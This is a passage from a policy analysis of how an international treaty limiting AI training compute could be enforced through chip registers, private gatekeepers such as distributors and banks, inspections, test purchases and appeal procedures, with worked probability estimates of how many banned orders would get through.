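The strictest of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American non-profit believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

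Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. A technical body would receive a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and updates at least every 90 days. Every transfer of AI chips would also need its approval. It would normally approve sales between members, but sales to other countries would face a presumption of denial, like most exports to parties on the Entity List.

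The draft relies on governments more than the other plans do. Inspectors watch the data centres, and intelligence agencies look for hidden ones. Members can sanction a violator and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments still lack the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages. A milder plan in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would allow training above a threshold if the developer passed safety audits.

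The draft treaty and the certification plan would both require approval for every buyer, so a new company with no history could not buy anything until someone had examined it. With a blacklist, a distributor may sell to anyone it does not recognise, and a banned developer can start again under a new name. The drawback of requiring approval is that honest buyers may have to wait for months, as many customers of American exporters already do.

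### How reliable four gatekeepers would be

Suppose that a banned developer orders servers through a new company. The order has to get past a distributor, a bank, a freight forwarder and a data centre, and each has a 60% chance of recognising who is behind it. If their chances are independent, the share of such orders that gets past all four is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256,

or about 2.6%.

The four firms' checks would not be independent if they all bought ownership records from the same company. If those records name the wrong owner in 40% of cases, all four firms miss the same buyers, and 40% of the orders get through. Even more get through if the buyer can choose a careless supplier and no other check applies.

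| Situation | Banned orders that get through |
|---|---:|
| Four independent checks, each catching 60% | 2.6% |
| Four checks that rely on the same faulty ownership data | 40% |
| One supplier of the buyer's choice, which catches 10% | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but all three situations resemble real ones. Commercial ownership databases draw on many of the same company registers. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips through a server builder after Nvidia had cut it off.

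A more realistic case combines independent and shared mistakes. Suppose that the ownership data hide 20% of banned buyers so well that nobody can recognise them, and that each gatekeeper catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but the share that gets past all four is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25^4 ≈ 0.203.

Adding a fifth gatekeeper would make almost no difference. Correcting half of the bad records would cut the failures roughly in half.

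A buyer can also try again under a different name. Even with four independent checks, ten such attempts would give it a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. Forming a company is cheap, so repeated attempts are a serious problem unless firms tell one another about the orders they refuse.

Adding checks also blocks more honest buyers. If four gatekeepers each independently refuse 5% of lawful orders by mistake, about 19% of lawful orders fail.

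### How much an agreement could let through

The failure rate an agreement can tolerate depends on how many chips a violation takes. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Heim and colleagues assume in one example that a training run lasts 90 days and uses 34% of the chips' theoretical speed. On those assumptions, a run at the draft treaty's limit would need

10^24 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 380 chips,

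or 48 servers. The 1,000 servers that Firm A, the Malaysian data-centre company, wants to buy could do about 20 such runs at once.

A limit of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 American order required developers to report their training, would be easier to enforce because a violator would need about 38,000 chips. But smugglers may be able to supply even that many. The median estimate for AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000, which would have been enough for three such runs at once if all of them were H100s.

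The number of chips needed to train a given model also falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability drops to a third every year. After three years, a model that once took 380 chips would take about 14, fewer than the draft treaty allows anyone to keep unmonitored. This is their main reason for restricting research. Without such restrictions, gatekeepers would have to examine smaller and smaller customers, until they were overwhelmed by alerts, as banks are.

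### What favours private enforcement

Far fewer companies supply advanced chips than handle money. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. A rule that binds these companies would cover most new AI chips, although China has begun to produce some with its own equipment.

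Large orders also bring in enough money to pay for careful checks, and far fewer innocent customers would trigger alerts. Suppose 500 customers worldwide rent enough computing to matter and 10 of them work for banned developers. A check that flags 95% of those 10 and 5% of the others would produce about 10 true alerts and 25 false ones. More than one alert in four would be real, compared with one in 530 in the earlier example of a bank screening a million customers.

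Hardware is also easier to track than money. Random inspections and location checks can help show whether chips are still where they should be, but banks have no equivalent way to check on money that has left an account.

### Buyers that refusals would not stop

A ban may raise the profit from breaking it. Suppose a distributor pays $30,000 for a chip and normally sells it for $40,000, a margin of 25%. If the fine is twice the value of the sale, a 12.5% chance of a fine is enough to remove the expected profit from an illegal sale. But a banned developer with no other source might offer $80,000. The distributor's margin would rise to 62.5%, and the chance of a fine would have to be above 31% to have the same effect.

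State-backed buyers are harder to stop because they can get around all four gatekeepers. A government can issue genuine papers to a false company, pay through a state bank, ship the goods on a state airline and order its own firms to ignore the list. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country might deliberately fail to find its own chips, and they would allow up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year. But under their draft, an inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, although each would still use its own intelligence agencies to look for violations.

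Refusing new sales does nothing about chips that developers already own. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the world's total. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The 380 chips needed for a run at the treaty limit fall in the uncertain part of that range. Those chips would draw about half a megawatt before cooling, too little to stand out in an industrial area.

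Suppliers in countries outside the agreement could fill the orders that members refuse. The size of this problem depends mostly on China, since few other countries could soon make competitive AI chips. If China joined, the remaining gap would mainly be non-members reselling chips or providing cloud access to them. If it stayed out, the agreement would amount to an expanded version of today's American controls.

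China would also have reason to distrust any list that looked like an American one. Egan and Heim's scheme treats a customer's presence on the Entity List as a warning sign. That was reasonable for an American law, but China would not accept it in a joint agreement. A distributor with business in both countries might also be sued in China for refusing a customer on an American list. A treaty list that both governments had approved would remove that conflict, but only if firms kept it separate from national lists that served other purposes.

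If the United States and China both joined, outside suppliers and distrust would be smaller problems, but secret state projects and existing chips would remain. Private firms could then usefully control large new orders from private developers, but they could not assure either government that the other was complying. That assurance would require inspectors and intelligence gathering, so the nuclear comparison, which Wagman rejects, fits better here than the financial one.

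### Conditions for a system that works

**Shared ownership data.** The reliability example shows that better records can matter more than extra gatekeepers. Each member state could tell the treaty body who owns the companies on its territory that buy large amounts of computing. A distributor would then ask the body whether a buyer was eligible and receive only a yes or no, much as firms can use Lithuania's published list without seeing anyone's shareholdings. Private investigators would also not have to make enquiries in China that might break Chinese law.

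Every firm that trusts a single register will repeat its mistakes, so gatekeepers should also report what only they can see. If the register lists a Malaysian family as the owner of Firm A, but the bank sees that all of Firm A's money comes from a developer in another country, the bank should report the difference and the body should investigate. Other members also need the right to challenge an entry, because a government might protect its own companies.

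Strict liability encourages firms to drop small customers regardless of the other rules, so firms need a clear safe harbour. A firm that consulted the register, carried out a short list of further checks and kept the records should not be liable for an error in the register. For the largest orders, the checks should include a site visit, because a site is harder to fake than documents. The protection should end as soon as the firm learns of a fact that contradicts the register.

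**Audits with test purchases.** Heim and colleagues complained that AI rules lacked random spot checks. The treaty body could send suppliers orders from invented companies with hidden links to a banned developer, much as the British regulator tests banks with prepared names. If it sent each supplier ten such orders and allowed one mistake, a supplier that catches 95% of them would pass about 91% of the time, one that catches 60% would pass about 5% of the time, and one that catches 10% would almost never pass. The body could then suspend the careless supplier before many buyers found it, which would address the worst row in the table.

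Some of the test orders should come from honest but unusual customers, such as a new company with foreign directors. These orders would show how often firms turn away lawful business, a figure missing from nearly all the evidence on overcompliance.

**Penalties for both errors.** Punishing firms only for illegal sales leads them to refuse too many legal ones, while punishing refusals, as China does, may lead them to hide their reasons. Suppliers should therefore have to send the treaty body a written reason for each large chip order they refuse. The body could order a supplier to reconsider, and fine it if it kept failing the tests with honest customers. Losing access to new chips would deter illegal sales more than a fine would, particularly when a banned buyer is offering double the normal price.

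Under the draft treaty's dispute procedure, an accused government has to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. A listed company needs a similar way to appeal, because losing its chips and cloud accounts could put it out of business within weeks. It should learn the main reasons for its listing and be able to put its case to someone who did not make the decision.

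The UN has a partial model. Since 2009, an ombudsperson has reviewed requests from people and companies to be removed from its al-Qaida sanctions list, which now also covers Islamic State. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list unless every member of the sanctions committee disagrees or one member gets the case referred to the Security Council. An AI body could use the same rule, so that neither the United States nor China could keep a company on the list merely by withholding its consent.
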